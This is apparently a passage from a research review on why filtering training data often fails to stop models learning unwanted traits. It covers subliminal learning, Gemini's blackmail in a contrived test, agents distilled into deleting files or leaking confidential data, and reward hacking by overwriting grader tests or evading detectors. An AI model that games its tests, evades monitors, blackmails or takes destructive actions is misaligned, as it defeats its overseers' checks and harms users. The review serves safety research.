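Another task involved biased coins, with one toss per document. To distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, a learner can check whether the observed share is above or below 75%. The share after n tosses typically strays from the true value by about √(0.75 × 0.25 / n), or 0.43/√n. Being right 90% of the time requires 1.28 times this error to fit within 0.05, so

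n ≈ (1.28 × 0.43 / 0.05)² ≈ 120

A small group of documents would not be enough to identify the coin. When asked which kind of coin they had seen, all the models preferred 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly. From the strength of this preference, the researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models had learned the difference even though their preferred answer didn't show it, so asking a model what it has inferred may miss something.

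When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 misidentified it as Istanbul, even when the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell London from Paris, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The researchers attribute these errors to a strong bias towards famous places from pretraining, so they used five very well-known cities in the main experiment.

The experiment is also easier than recovering censored knowledge in one important respect, because GPT-3.5 already knew where Paris was and what people eat there, and only had to work out that the label referred to it. A model that had never read about Paris could use the distances to place a city in northern France, but could not learn from them what people eat there. The biology filters may have worked partly because general science can point towards a missing fact without supplying the details.

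### When to expect reconstruction

Related material in the remaining data is the best-supported predictor of whether a model will still learn what was withheld. It explains why the models could learn "a beautiful five days" without reading it, and why deleting whole words did more damage than deleting patterns. A narrow filter can therefore remove nearly everything it targets and still fail to prevent the learning. Dai and colleagues' results suggest a way to check for this in advance, by measuring how much a behaviour depends on the data that the filter would leave in.

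In Dai and colleagues' experiments, removing the indirect evidence for a rule usually lowered the models' scores most on the rules they had learned least well from the full data (the rank correlation was −0.78). But a behaviour can look firmly established while depending on a small part of the data. One exception to the pattern was a rule about the word "only". The models scored 82% on it, but removing its indirect evidence lowered that score by 42 points more than removing random sentences did.

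Simple and familiar answers are easier to reconstruct. Treutlein and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of mathematical functions named only by random strings of letters. The model could usually write down a definition such as x + 14, even when the constant was unusual, as in x + 883, but it struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. It did poorly, though better than chance, when the data came from a mixture of two unnamed functions.

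There is less evidence on the effect of model size. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. On three of them it was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage seems to come from drawing better conclusions from the data. But the two models may differ in more than size. Both are also far behind current models, so their failures in 2024 are weak evidence about what a model could infer today. The grammar experiments used much smaller models. Larger corpora also let more examples through an imperfect filter, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is inferring better or has seen more leaked examples.

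A larger model can reconstruct withheld information only if the remaining data imply it. It might infer a simple rule from fewer hints, but it couldn't infer an arbitrary name or number that nothing else implies. This suggests that an arbitrary habit, such as ending every reply with a particular made-up word, should be easy to withhold. Flattery should be much harder, because it is a simple extension of politeness, praise and agreement, which developers would want to keep in the data.

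## Traits that survive when their examples are removed from fine-tuning

If a model learns flattery as part of a persona, a filter for flattering remarks may miss most of the examples that teach it. Fine-tuning is a convenient way to test whether models learn traits one by one or in bundles, because the datasets are small enough for researchers to score every example, remove some and retrain.

### Seven habits of an assistant

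Rosser and Lee tested seven habits of their 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant. The assistant told distressed users that their feelings were valid, used bold type, presented both sides of a question, cited ethical theories such as utilitarianism, favoured liberal political positions, favoured the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and refused harmful requests while steering the user towards something else. For each habit, they wrote 100 test questions and had a language model score the answers.

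They then ranked all 25,000 training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a habit. In the simplest method, they had a language model check each example for anything that might encourage the habit, even indirectly. Another method used a probe, a simple classifier that detects a habit from a model's internal activity. The most elaborate method estimated each example's effect from gradients, as Dai and colleagues did for grammar.

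Removing the top 10% or 25% of the examples generally weakened a habit no more than removing the same number at random. This was true even of the habit of saying "your feelings are valid", although only about 300 of the examples contained the word "feeling". Refusal was the only clear exception. The probe also seemed to work for ethical theories, but that training run had gone badly, and the model's scores on the other habits were also close to those of a model without fine-tuning.

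Perhaps the ranking methods don't work. Rosser and Lee tested this on the mixture of reckless financial advice and harmless conversations, where they knew which examples caused the trait. Each method chose 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to remove.

| Method of choosing | Financial examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
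| Gradients | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Internal activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The harmful answers disappeared even though the judge missed 163 financial examples. So the methods can find a trait's source when it has one. But this was an easy test, because the bad examples made up half of the data and were all of one kind. A method could pass it and still miss thousands of examples that each contribute a little.

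When Rosser and Lee deleted the asterisks that mark bold type in the training data, the share of answers with bold type didn't fall, even though such a clearly marked habit should be the easiest to remove. They also trained a model on programming problems alone. It still presented both sides of questions and leaned liberal, although programming problems seem unlikely to teach political opinions. Bold type and validation of feelings appeared more weakly, and refusal didn't increase. When they added the examples that the judge or probe had linked most strongly to refusal, the model began to refuse.

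Refusal therefore appears to have its own source, while most of the other habits seem to develop with almost any assistant training.

### Habits from before fine-tuning

Rosser and Lee suspect that midtraining had already given the model most of these habits as part of an assistant persona. Before fine-tuning, the model gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, so its habits were rarely visible. When the researchers started this earlier model's reasoning with the word "Okay", or counted only its usable answers, its scores on every habit moved closer to the fine-tuned model's, and for some habits the difference disappeared.

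A clear difference remained for bold type, validation of feelings and refusal, the same three habits that were weaker after training on code. The researchers also cut off answers just before a habit appeared and had both models continue them. The results suggested that fine-tuning had really taught validation and refusal.

That explains why filtering worked for refusal, but not why it failed for validation. Rosser and Lee repeated the experiment with a copy of Olmo 3 that had been through pretraining but not midtraining, and trained it for four times as long. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validation at the 10% level, so midtraining had probably taught the model part of the habit, or at least given it a character that the habit suited.

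Rosser and Lee's experiments were small, using about 1% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and training only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. Their assistant gave usable answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published version. This makes the scores hard to interpret, because a habit can become rarer just from the model answering badly. In the runs without midtraining, models with weaker habits were often worse assistants too.

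Readers of the post raised other objections. One tried a quick replication and found that removing bold type from the right examples did help. The model in this replication used bold type in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The reader warned that the replication might have subtle errors, but if the higher figure is right, there was much less room for fine-tuning to increase the use of bold type, and so much less for a filter to prevent. Another reader suggested that the features that evoke a persona are spread through the text in ways nobody can interpret, and wondered how anyone could disprove this.

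### Dropping a prompt or replacing its answer

Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared deletion with substitution for three unwanted traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model doubted that the year was 2026 when summarizing documents from that year. It expressed negative emotions when a user kept telling it that it was wrong. It also sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test the researchers call highly contrived.

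The team took a version of Flash without fine-tuning and trained it on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, changing only which model had written the answers. Flash showed both the date confusion and the blackmail when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These traits largely disappeared when it was trained on the answers in the Olmo data, which came from other developers' models. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave the same pattern. Training on the new prompts reduced negative emotion whichever model had written the answers, so this trait seemed to depend on something particular to Gemini's fine-tuning prompts.

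The researchers then looked for the prompts that mattered for each trait. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where either the Gemini or the Olmo answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they picked the 540 where either answer involved role-play.

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers | Olmo answers | Present |
| Olmo answers | Gemini answers | Absent |
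| Dropped | Gemini answers | Present, almost unchanged |

5% to 8% of the prompts were enough to produce each trait. The researchers say that when these prompts are removed, related behaviour in the remaining answers "leaks in" and takes their place. They suspect that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with fictional situations, and that it can learn this tendency from many kinds of answers.

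A simple calculation shows how dropping and replacing examples could have such different effects. Imagine that fine-tuning chooses between two characters that start out equally likely, one that blackmails and one that doesn't. Each of 100 training answers is 1.1 times as likely to come from the first character. Together they favour it by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800 to 1. After the developer drops ten of them, the odds are still 1.1⁹⁰, or about 5,300 to 1. But if the developer replaces those ten with answers that are three times as likely to come from the second character, the odds become

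1.1⁹⁰ / 3¹⁰ ≈ 0.09

and the blackmailing character now has a probability of only about 8%.

Real training isn't a choice between two ready-made characters, but the calculation suggests why removing a tenth or even a quarter of Rosser and Lee's examples changed so little. Adding examples of good conduct works like replacing the removed examples, since both supply evidence for a different character.

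### Which explanations survive

Google DeepMind's team started with seven explanations for why filters failed. The results count against several of them, at least for date confusion and blackmail.

| Explanation | What the Gemini results suggest |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait pass the filter, and the model generalizes from them | Still plausible |
| The answers carry a hidden signal unrelated to their meaning | Weakened, because teacher and student started from different parameters |
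| Fine-tuning calls up a single Gemini persona from pretraining | Weakened, because the three traits behave differently |
| The model infers from all the fine-tuning data what kind of assistant it is | Still plausible, with mild support |
| The prompts leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Weakened, because new answers to the same prompts removed the traits |
| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the answers are | Weakened for the same reason |
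| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the fine-tuning data | Weakened for the same reason |

The mild support comes from runs that mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, as it would if every answer added a little evidence. Blackmail increased at a smaller share. It increased even when the only Gemini answers were to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total. When Gemini answered only one group of prompts, date confusion increased only if those prompts were about dates.

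That the finished Olmo model didn't blackmail is weak evidence, because it hardly ever recognized the opportunity. Flash trained on Olmo answers recognized the opportunity only slightly less often than Flash trained on other answers, but was the least likely to blackmail when it did recognize it. The Olmo answers therefore seem to have changed Flash's inclination to blackmail.

The two most plausible explanations are hard to tell apart. A model may learn to blackmail from milder role-play, which a better filter might also catch. Or it may infer a character from thousands of ordinary answers, in which case there may be nothing for a filter to catch. Either could also help explain why training on solutions that a filter passed as honest can still increase reward hacking.

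### A preference hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning is the most extreme case of a trait surviving the removal of its examples. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described it in 2025, according to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). In the standard experiment, researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student never receives the instruction about owls, but it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

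The size of the effect varies widely. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could adjust all its parameters, and 87% of the time when training could adjust only the smallest possible adapter.

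Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same parameters. A simplified version uses the same kind of inner product as the formula for the side effects of an update. Let the teacher acquire its trait through a small change Δ to the shared starting parameters. For any input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small step to reduce its squared error in imitating these outputs, its parameters change by

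step = η · JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

⟨Δ, step⟩ = η · ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η · ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the teacher learned its trait through a gradient step, the student's step slightly strengthens the trait or leaves it unchanged.

The theorem applies only to small steps and doesn't establish how strong the trait will become. It also requires the student and teacher to start from the same parameters. If the student starts from different parameters, with a matrix K in place of J, the corresponding term is η · ΔᵀKᵀJΔ, which can be positive or negative. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that the student needs the same internal structures as the teacher to trace the numbers back to the preference.

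In many experiments, the teacher's preference comes from an instruction, so its parameters don't change. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, suggest that such an instruction has roughly the same effect as steering the model in a fixed direction. When they trained students on number sequences from steered teachers, the students always learned the direction, even when they never expressed the preference.

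### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubted that the effect matters much in practice. LoRA, the usual method of training adapters, limits each change to a small number of directions, and this number is called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when the student could adjust all its parameters.

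Whether the student showed the preference it had learned also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before a conversation. Before training, the Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. The researchers then trained it on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. After training, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen.

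Feng and colleagues think the result about rank came from poorly chosen learning rates. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the effect steadily strengthened as the rank fell. Penalizing large changes to the parameters also strengthened it. They suggest that both restrictions favour simple solutions, and that a general liking for cats may be a simpler way to reproduce the teacher's numbers than memorizing thousands of small irregularities.

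Students can still acquire the preference when all their parameters are trained, if they are given much more data. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), Morgulis and Hewitt report that the effect persists under full fine-tuning when they steer the teacher directly rather than instruct it. If training only an adapter makes models more likely to learn broad traits from scattered evidence, filtering may have looked less effective in Rosser and Lee's experiments than it would be in full fine-tuning.

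The amount of data matters a great deal. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations of subliminal learning usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model an "evil" system prompt and trained student models on numbers it generated. They then asked each student 300 questions and had language models judge whether the answers were unsafe.

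| Training data | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Numbers from a teacher without the evil prompt | 2.0% |
| 10,000 examples from the evil teacher | 10.7% |
| 20,000 examples | 23.0% |
| 40,000 examples | 33.7% |

More data also made the trait more specific. With 1,000 examples, a teacher model that preferred tigers might produce a student that preferred lions. Of the 16 animals tested as the intended preference, only 2 stood out from all the alternatives at that size, compared with 14 at 40,000 examples.

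Basic statistics can account for this pattern. If each example pushes the student towards the trait by an average of s, with random variation σ, then n independent examples give a total push of n · s and a total variation of √n · σ. The trait stands out by the ratio

√n · s / σ

If s is a hundredth of σ, the ratio is about 0.3 for 1,000 examples and 2 for 40,000. Repeating the same examples also repeats their random variation, so it should help less than adding new ones. Consistent with this, Dong and colleagues found that when the total amount of training was fixed, the trait became clearer as the number of different examples rose.

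The formula also shows why removing some of the data is a poor defence against this kind of signal. Discarding a quarter of 40,000 examples lowers the ratio only from 2 to about 1.7. Even if a developer tests a small sample and finds nothing, a model trained on the full dataset may still acquire the trait.

### Teachers and students that don't match

If subliminal learning needed shared starting parameters, developers could avoid it by using data from unrelated models. Tang and colleagues tested whether it needs them on Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models. They trained many students with different settings and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group did. They then measured how much more likely the counted students had become to name the animal.

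| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
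| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can occur without shared parameters, but it is then usually tiny. The strongest results between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

The seemingly meaningless numbers carried some information about the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher had used each number at the start of its answers. These scrambled sequences still passed on 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. Earlier experiments on larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers largely destroyed the effect.

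These results weaken one of Google DeepMind's arguments. The team counted the different starting parameters of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash as evidence against subliminal learning. That difference makes a large effect less likely, but it doesn't rule out subliminal learning. The team also noted that the student didn't simply copy the teacher, since it had less date confusion but blackmailed more often.

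Ordinary text seems to carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do. Dong and colleagues gave a Qwen teacher a false identity, such as GPT, and trained a Gemma student on its filtered output. All five identities they tried eventually became the student's most likely answer about what it was. In phantom transfer experiments, a teacher with a preference, such as admiration for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary questions, and researchers remove every answer that seems to mention or favour the country. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often still detect the preference in the remaining answers. Phantom transfer may therefore happen because mild examples get past the filter, which would fit Google DeepMind's first explanation better than the idea of a signal with no meaning.

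### Agents that learn to delete

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) looked for the same effect in agents, which act by using software tools. They trained a teacher on 150 tasks that called for deleting files or accounts. The teacher then completed harmless tasks such as listing directories, and the researchers discarded every record containing a destructive command or any of 25 groups of related words. They trained a student built on the same model on the remaining records and gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

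The student's first choice was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of this increase came from the format of the training data. The teacher wrote very short plans, and a student that learns from them to act at once has less chance to choose something safer. A control student, whose teacher had learned to use reversible actions in the same format, chose a destructive action 6.9% of the time.

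In a more realistic test, the agents could investigate first and their commands took effect.

| Model | Runs that destroyed something |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.4% |
| Control student with the same format | 11.2% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 33.9% |

The researchers asked a second language model to flag even hints of destruction. It removed only one of 1,200 records, and the effect didn't shrink. The effect also appeared when the teacher and student came from different model families. Qwen-based students with a Llama teacher chose destructive actions 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen model.

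The training runs behind these averages varied a lot. Three runs of the main experiment gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, and one of the three runs for the Qwen students fell well below the original model. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's records and almost none from the control teachers, so the remaining tasks may also have carried information about what was missing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted in larger models for which the filter kept most of the data.

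Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tried removing only the harmful steps from training records instead of removing whole records. The data were about 1,000 invented records of agents at work. In some, the agents shut down other programs or used resources without permission. Dixit measured how often a 70-billion-parameter Llama model leaked confidential information in an unrelated scenario after training.

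| Training data | Leaks |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Records written to be harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| A public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |

Deleting the harmful steps made no measurable difference, while writing harmless records from the start avoided almost half of the increase. The remaining steps may still have reflected a plan to do harm, or the deletions may have left gaps that hinted at what was removed. Harmless records from a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, led to a lower leak rate, 11.0%. Dixit used only one version of the test scenario, so the exact rates could depend heavily on its wording.

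### Correct answers with a character

Developers often train small models on correct answers from larger ones. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether such answers can pass on a trait unrelated to their content. They used 22 short scenarios to make one copy of Qwen3-32B more willing to accept harm to people for the sake of its task, and another copy less willing. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers.

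Smaller models from several families were trained on these answers and tested on workplace decisions where the efficient choice risked hurting someone. A Granite student avoided the harm 51.5% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28.1% after learning from the other teacher. For a student based on an older Qwen model, the figures were 58.7% and 31.0%. A second pair of teachers, based on a Mistral model, had weaker and less consistent effects.

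Part of the signal was in the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen blocked learning at these positions, the gap between the two Granite students shrank from 23.5 points to 9.5. For the Qwen students, it shrank only from 27.7 to 19.6. Blocking the same number of random positions had little effect. Having another model rewrite all the answers didn't remove the gap either.

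Further training to prefer safe answers made the students more cautious, but a difference remained between them. After this training, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 65.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a student of the unmodified teacher.

### How large the bundles are

These experiments suggest that models often learn traits together, but that some traits can change without others. Tang and Yen's students became either more or less willing to accept harm, yet showed no consistent change in how often they complied with harmful requests. Dang and colleagues' destructive students usually obeyed when a task explicitly forbade deletion. Dong and colleagues' evil teacher made its students' opinions much worse without noticeably changing how they began their replies to harmful requests. Refusal also differed from the other habits in Rosser and Lee's experiments.

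Traits don't always group the way a person would group them. In Gemini, role-play and blackmail depended on the same prompts, while date confusion depended on a separate set. A developer who wants to withhold a trait therefore has to find out by experiment which other training examples produce it. Replacing the answers to a group of prompts and retraining is a more informative test than deleting the prompts, since the Gemini prompts looked irrelevant when the researchers only deleted them.

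It also matters who writes the training data. A filter examines answers one at a time, and the traits in these experiments mostly survived because they were spread over many answers that looked harmless. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing a teacher without the unwanted trait, provided they have tested the teacher in enough situations to know that it lacks the trait.

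## Reinforcement learning with loopholes closed, screened out or penalised

A developer can inspect every fine-tuning example before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own examples during training. A behaviour that starts out very rare can therefore soon fill the training data if a flaw in the scoring rewards it.

### The same training with and without a loophole

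In *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a programming environment in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, can overwrite the tests that grade it. The prompt gives the name of the function that will check the answer. If the model's code defines a function with the same name, that function replaces the real one, so an empty function lets any answer pass. The prompt doesn't suggest doing this, and before training the model tried it in only 0.09% of its answers.

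The researchers trained some copies of the model with the loophole open and others on the same problems with it closed. They tested all the copies on problems where the loophole was open. The copies trained with the loophole open had found it in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps, and they hacked 79% of the test problems. In another 14% of cases, they solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the tests. The copies trained with the loophole closed hacked about 0% of the time.

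This is the clearest case of prevention in reinforcement learning, but it covers only one loophole, and the researchers didn't run a relearning test. The original model learned the hack in fewer than 100 steps, so a copy trained in the clean environment might learn it just as fast if someone later opened the loophole. That would still count as prevention, but it would last only while the loophole stayed closed.

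### Why dropping the hacks doesn't drop the habit

Developers can't close a loophole they don't know about, and some known loopholes are impractical to close. The researchers therefore also left the loophole open and used a perfect detector, which checked every answer against the true tests. When they screened out the flagged answers, the trained model hacked 0.9% of the time, and attempts to overwrite the tests slowly increased during training. When they penalized the flagged answers instead, hacking stayed at about 0%.

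The researchers had expected a perfect detector to eliminate hacking either way, but the detector flagged an answer only if the code failed the true tests. A correct solution that also overwrote the tests passed the screen and earned the full reward, so training could still strengthen the habit of overwriting tests.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the model writes 100 answers to problems that it solves 20% of the time, and 10 of the answers overwrite the tests. Two of those 10 are correct and eight are hacks. Counting a pass as 1, the average rewards are:

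| Treatment of hacks | Answers that overwrite the tests | Answers that leave the tests alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 (10 answers) | 0.2 (90 answers) |
| Screened out | 1.0 (2 answers) | 0.2 (90 answers) |
| Penalized by 1 | 0.2 (10 answers) | 0.2 (90 answers) |

Screening removes every overwriting answer that is wrong, so the remaining ones are all correct and still get a perfect score. Training pushes the model in the same direction as before, but with a fifth as many examples. The penalty removes the advantage of overwriting altogether. The shared weight in the flattery example had a similar effect.

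With a perfect detector, both treatments also produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole. The researchers don't know why, but they raise the possibility that the model also tried to override functions in the clean environment, where such attempts were much harder to notice.

### How accurate a detector has to be

Outside an experiment, developers rarely have a perfect detector. Suppose a detector catches a share c of hacks, the penalty equals the reward for passing, and the model can honestly solve a share a of the problems. An honest attempt then earns a on average and a hack earns 1 − c, so hacking pays whenever

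1 − c > a

A detector that catches 90% of hacks is therefore too weak for problems that the model solves less than 10% of the time. False alarms make this worse by lowering the average reward for honest attempts.

The researchers made weaker detectors by randomly reversing some of the perfect detector's verdicts, and also tested two realistic ones, a language model acting as judge and a probe. In most runs, hacking either stayed near zero or reached 40% to 60%. It rose above 20% in four of the screening runs but only one of the penalty runs. In one of those four screening runs, the screen was discarding more than half of the answers, so the few hacks it missed made up most of what the model learned from. With penalties, an inaccurate detector also penalized good code, and the models became slightly worse programmers than with screening.

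Accuracy alone didn't determine the result. With a penalty, the probe held the hacking rate to 0%, although it was right only about 80% of the time during training. The detector with 10% of its verdicts reversed allowed an average rate of 15%, because the model learned to hack in one of the three runs. With so few runs, the difference may be luck, but the researchers suggest that the probe may have reacted to early signs of hacking. If so, it also penalized some of the related habits that screening doesn't affect.

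Real errors also tend to follow a pattern that a model can learn, which makes them harder to deal with than random ones. In a follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda report that models can learn to evade even highly accurate detectors. Detectors suppressed hacking better when they gave the model more information to learn from, but models also evaded those detectors more often. Adding easier problems to the training set could also reduce hacking, as the inequality would predict. The researchers used these lessons to build detectors for a medical chatbot that could score well through flattery and a biography writer that could score well by inventing facts. Hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%.

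### One hack in place of another

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied detectors that always miss the same kind of hack. In their simplest environment, a very small model answers questions such as what colour a banana is. The right answer earns 1.0, and each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" earns another 0.1, which is meant to be the hack. The detector flags the last three words but never "indeed".

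Without any intervention, the model learned to use both "indeed" and "actually" often. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.2 from every flagged answer. "A banana is yellow" still scores 1.0, "A banana is actually yellow" falls from 1.1 to 0.9, and "A banana is indeed yellow" still scores 1.1. The detector misses "indeed", so that answer now scores highest, and the model settled on that word when the researchers used a penalty. Screening out flagged answers doesn't help, because the answer with "indeed" scores highest among the rest. Across six environments of this kind, models trained with either method hacked almost entirely in ways the detector missed.

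*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in a more realistic environment. The model gets a few numbers and has to combine them with arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test, and earns the reward if the solution passes the test it returned. It can therefore cheat by making the test accept anything, removing the rule that each number must appear once, or changing the problem to an easier one.

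Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in this environment with a detector that caught every case of the first hack and none of the others. Without intervention, the model used the first hack in most of its answers. Penalising the detected cases eliminated that hack, but the model removed the rule about the numbers in about 26% of its answers, and a developer relying on the detector would have missed this.

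The model was already using the second hack before the penalty was introduced. After an earlier fine-tuning stage, it used the first hack in 2.0% of its answers and the second in 1.6%. Use of the first probably grew faster until the penalty stopped it, which then allowed use of the second to grow.

### Which loophole comes next

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, developed a way to predict this. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with another language model as judge. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers multiplied three numbers to get what they call a loophole's exposure:

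exposure = N · p · f

N is the number of answers in each training step, p is the share of answers that contain the nonsense, and f is the share of those answers that the judge accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded hacks per step at the start of training.

The experiments used 256 answers per step. If the model produces one pattern 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is about 6.1 rewarded answers per step. If it produces a second pattern only 0.3% of the time, the exposure is about 0.7, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. A hack's frequency usually rose sharply after several hundred rewards. At a constant rate, the first pattern would take about 65 steps to collect 400 rewards and the second about 580, which is longer than any of the runs. The model may therefore not exploit the pattern that the judge accepts most often.

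Hacking took off in 12 of the main runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure took off first in all 12. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was first in only six. No pattern with an exposure below 1.9 took off within the 300 steps. The researchers repeated four runs with one pattern blocked. In two of them, they blocked the pattern that had taken off first, and another took its place. Blocking delayed hacking by only 10 steps in one of these runs and 20 in the other.

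So closing a loophole can prevent hacking if the model rarely finds the others. In a longer run, or with more answers per step, closing it might only delay hacking. The low starting rates also explain why the researchers had to add the nonsense answers to an earlier fine-tuning stage. Without this addition, the model almost never produced them and didn't learn to hack, much as Clay and colleagues' model never learned a film line that it never produced.

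Earlier training stages can supply this starting rate by accident. Khalifa and colleagues left the loopholes in their arithmetic game open and trained eight models, but only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that passed the tests. This is common practice, but o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of the solutions. When the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to hack in 80% to 90% of their answers. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly hacked at all, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. One of these, Qwen3-4B, found the test-overwriting loophole in every one of Wong, Engels and Nanda's runs, so whether a model finds a loophole evidently depends on the environment too.

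The fine-tuning examples also affected how the models hacked. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost entirely by making the test accept anything. A smaller Qwen model that had discovered hacking on its own changed the target number instead.

### Letting the model learn the hack, then removing it

Ward and colleagues proposed a method called GRAFT, which lets the model learn from its hacks, but in a part of the network that developers can delete. They add two sets of new parameters to a model and freeze the original ones. Both new sets learn from each answer unless the detector flags it, in which case only the first set learns from it, with a doubled update. After training, the developers delete the first set and keep the second.

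The detector never changes the reward, so the model gains no extra reward from hacks the detector misses. In the arithmetic game, the complete model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of its answers. After the researchers deleted the first set of parameters, hacking of every kind fell to about 1.6%. The model then hacked less, and solved more problems honestly, than it had before the reinforcement learning. When the researchers had not directed the flagged answers to the set they deleted, the model hacked about 22% of the time.

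It is less clear why this also works for hacks the detector misses. In the arithmetic game, these hacks never became common, probably because the model was already earning its reward through the detectable hack. That explanation doesn't fit the results in some of the toy environments, where the model kept using undetected hacks throughout training. The researchers suggest that the removable parameters may learn a general tendency to hack, which leaves less for the other parameters to learn, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

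The method also has drawbacks. Useful skills can end up in the parameters that developers delete. If the complete model hacks every time, it never produces an honest answer to learn from. The researchers also chose environments where they knew penalties would fail, so the results don't show how often developers would need the method.

In another experiment, they compared GRAFT with perfect filtering. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of agents at work, half of which contained hacks. GRAFT had labels for only a fifth of the hacks, while the perfect filter removed them all. When told to look for ways to cheat on 99 new tasks, the filtered model cheated on about 30% of them, roughly as often as the model had before training, and the GRAFT model never cheated. The researchers trained only one model with each method, and a model that won't hack when told to may be disobedient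 rather than honest. Still, the comparison shows a limit of withholding, since removing every hack from the data kept the model from learning more hacks but didn't reduce its existing willingness to hack.

### Honest answers with suspect reasoning

A model rewarded only for honest answers may still learn something else from the reasoning that led to them. In 2025, researchers advised by Alex Turner tested this using programming problems with a few visible tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

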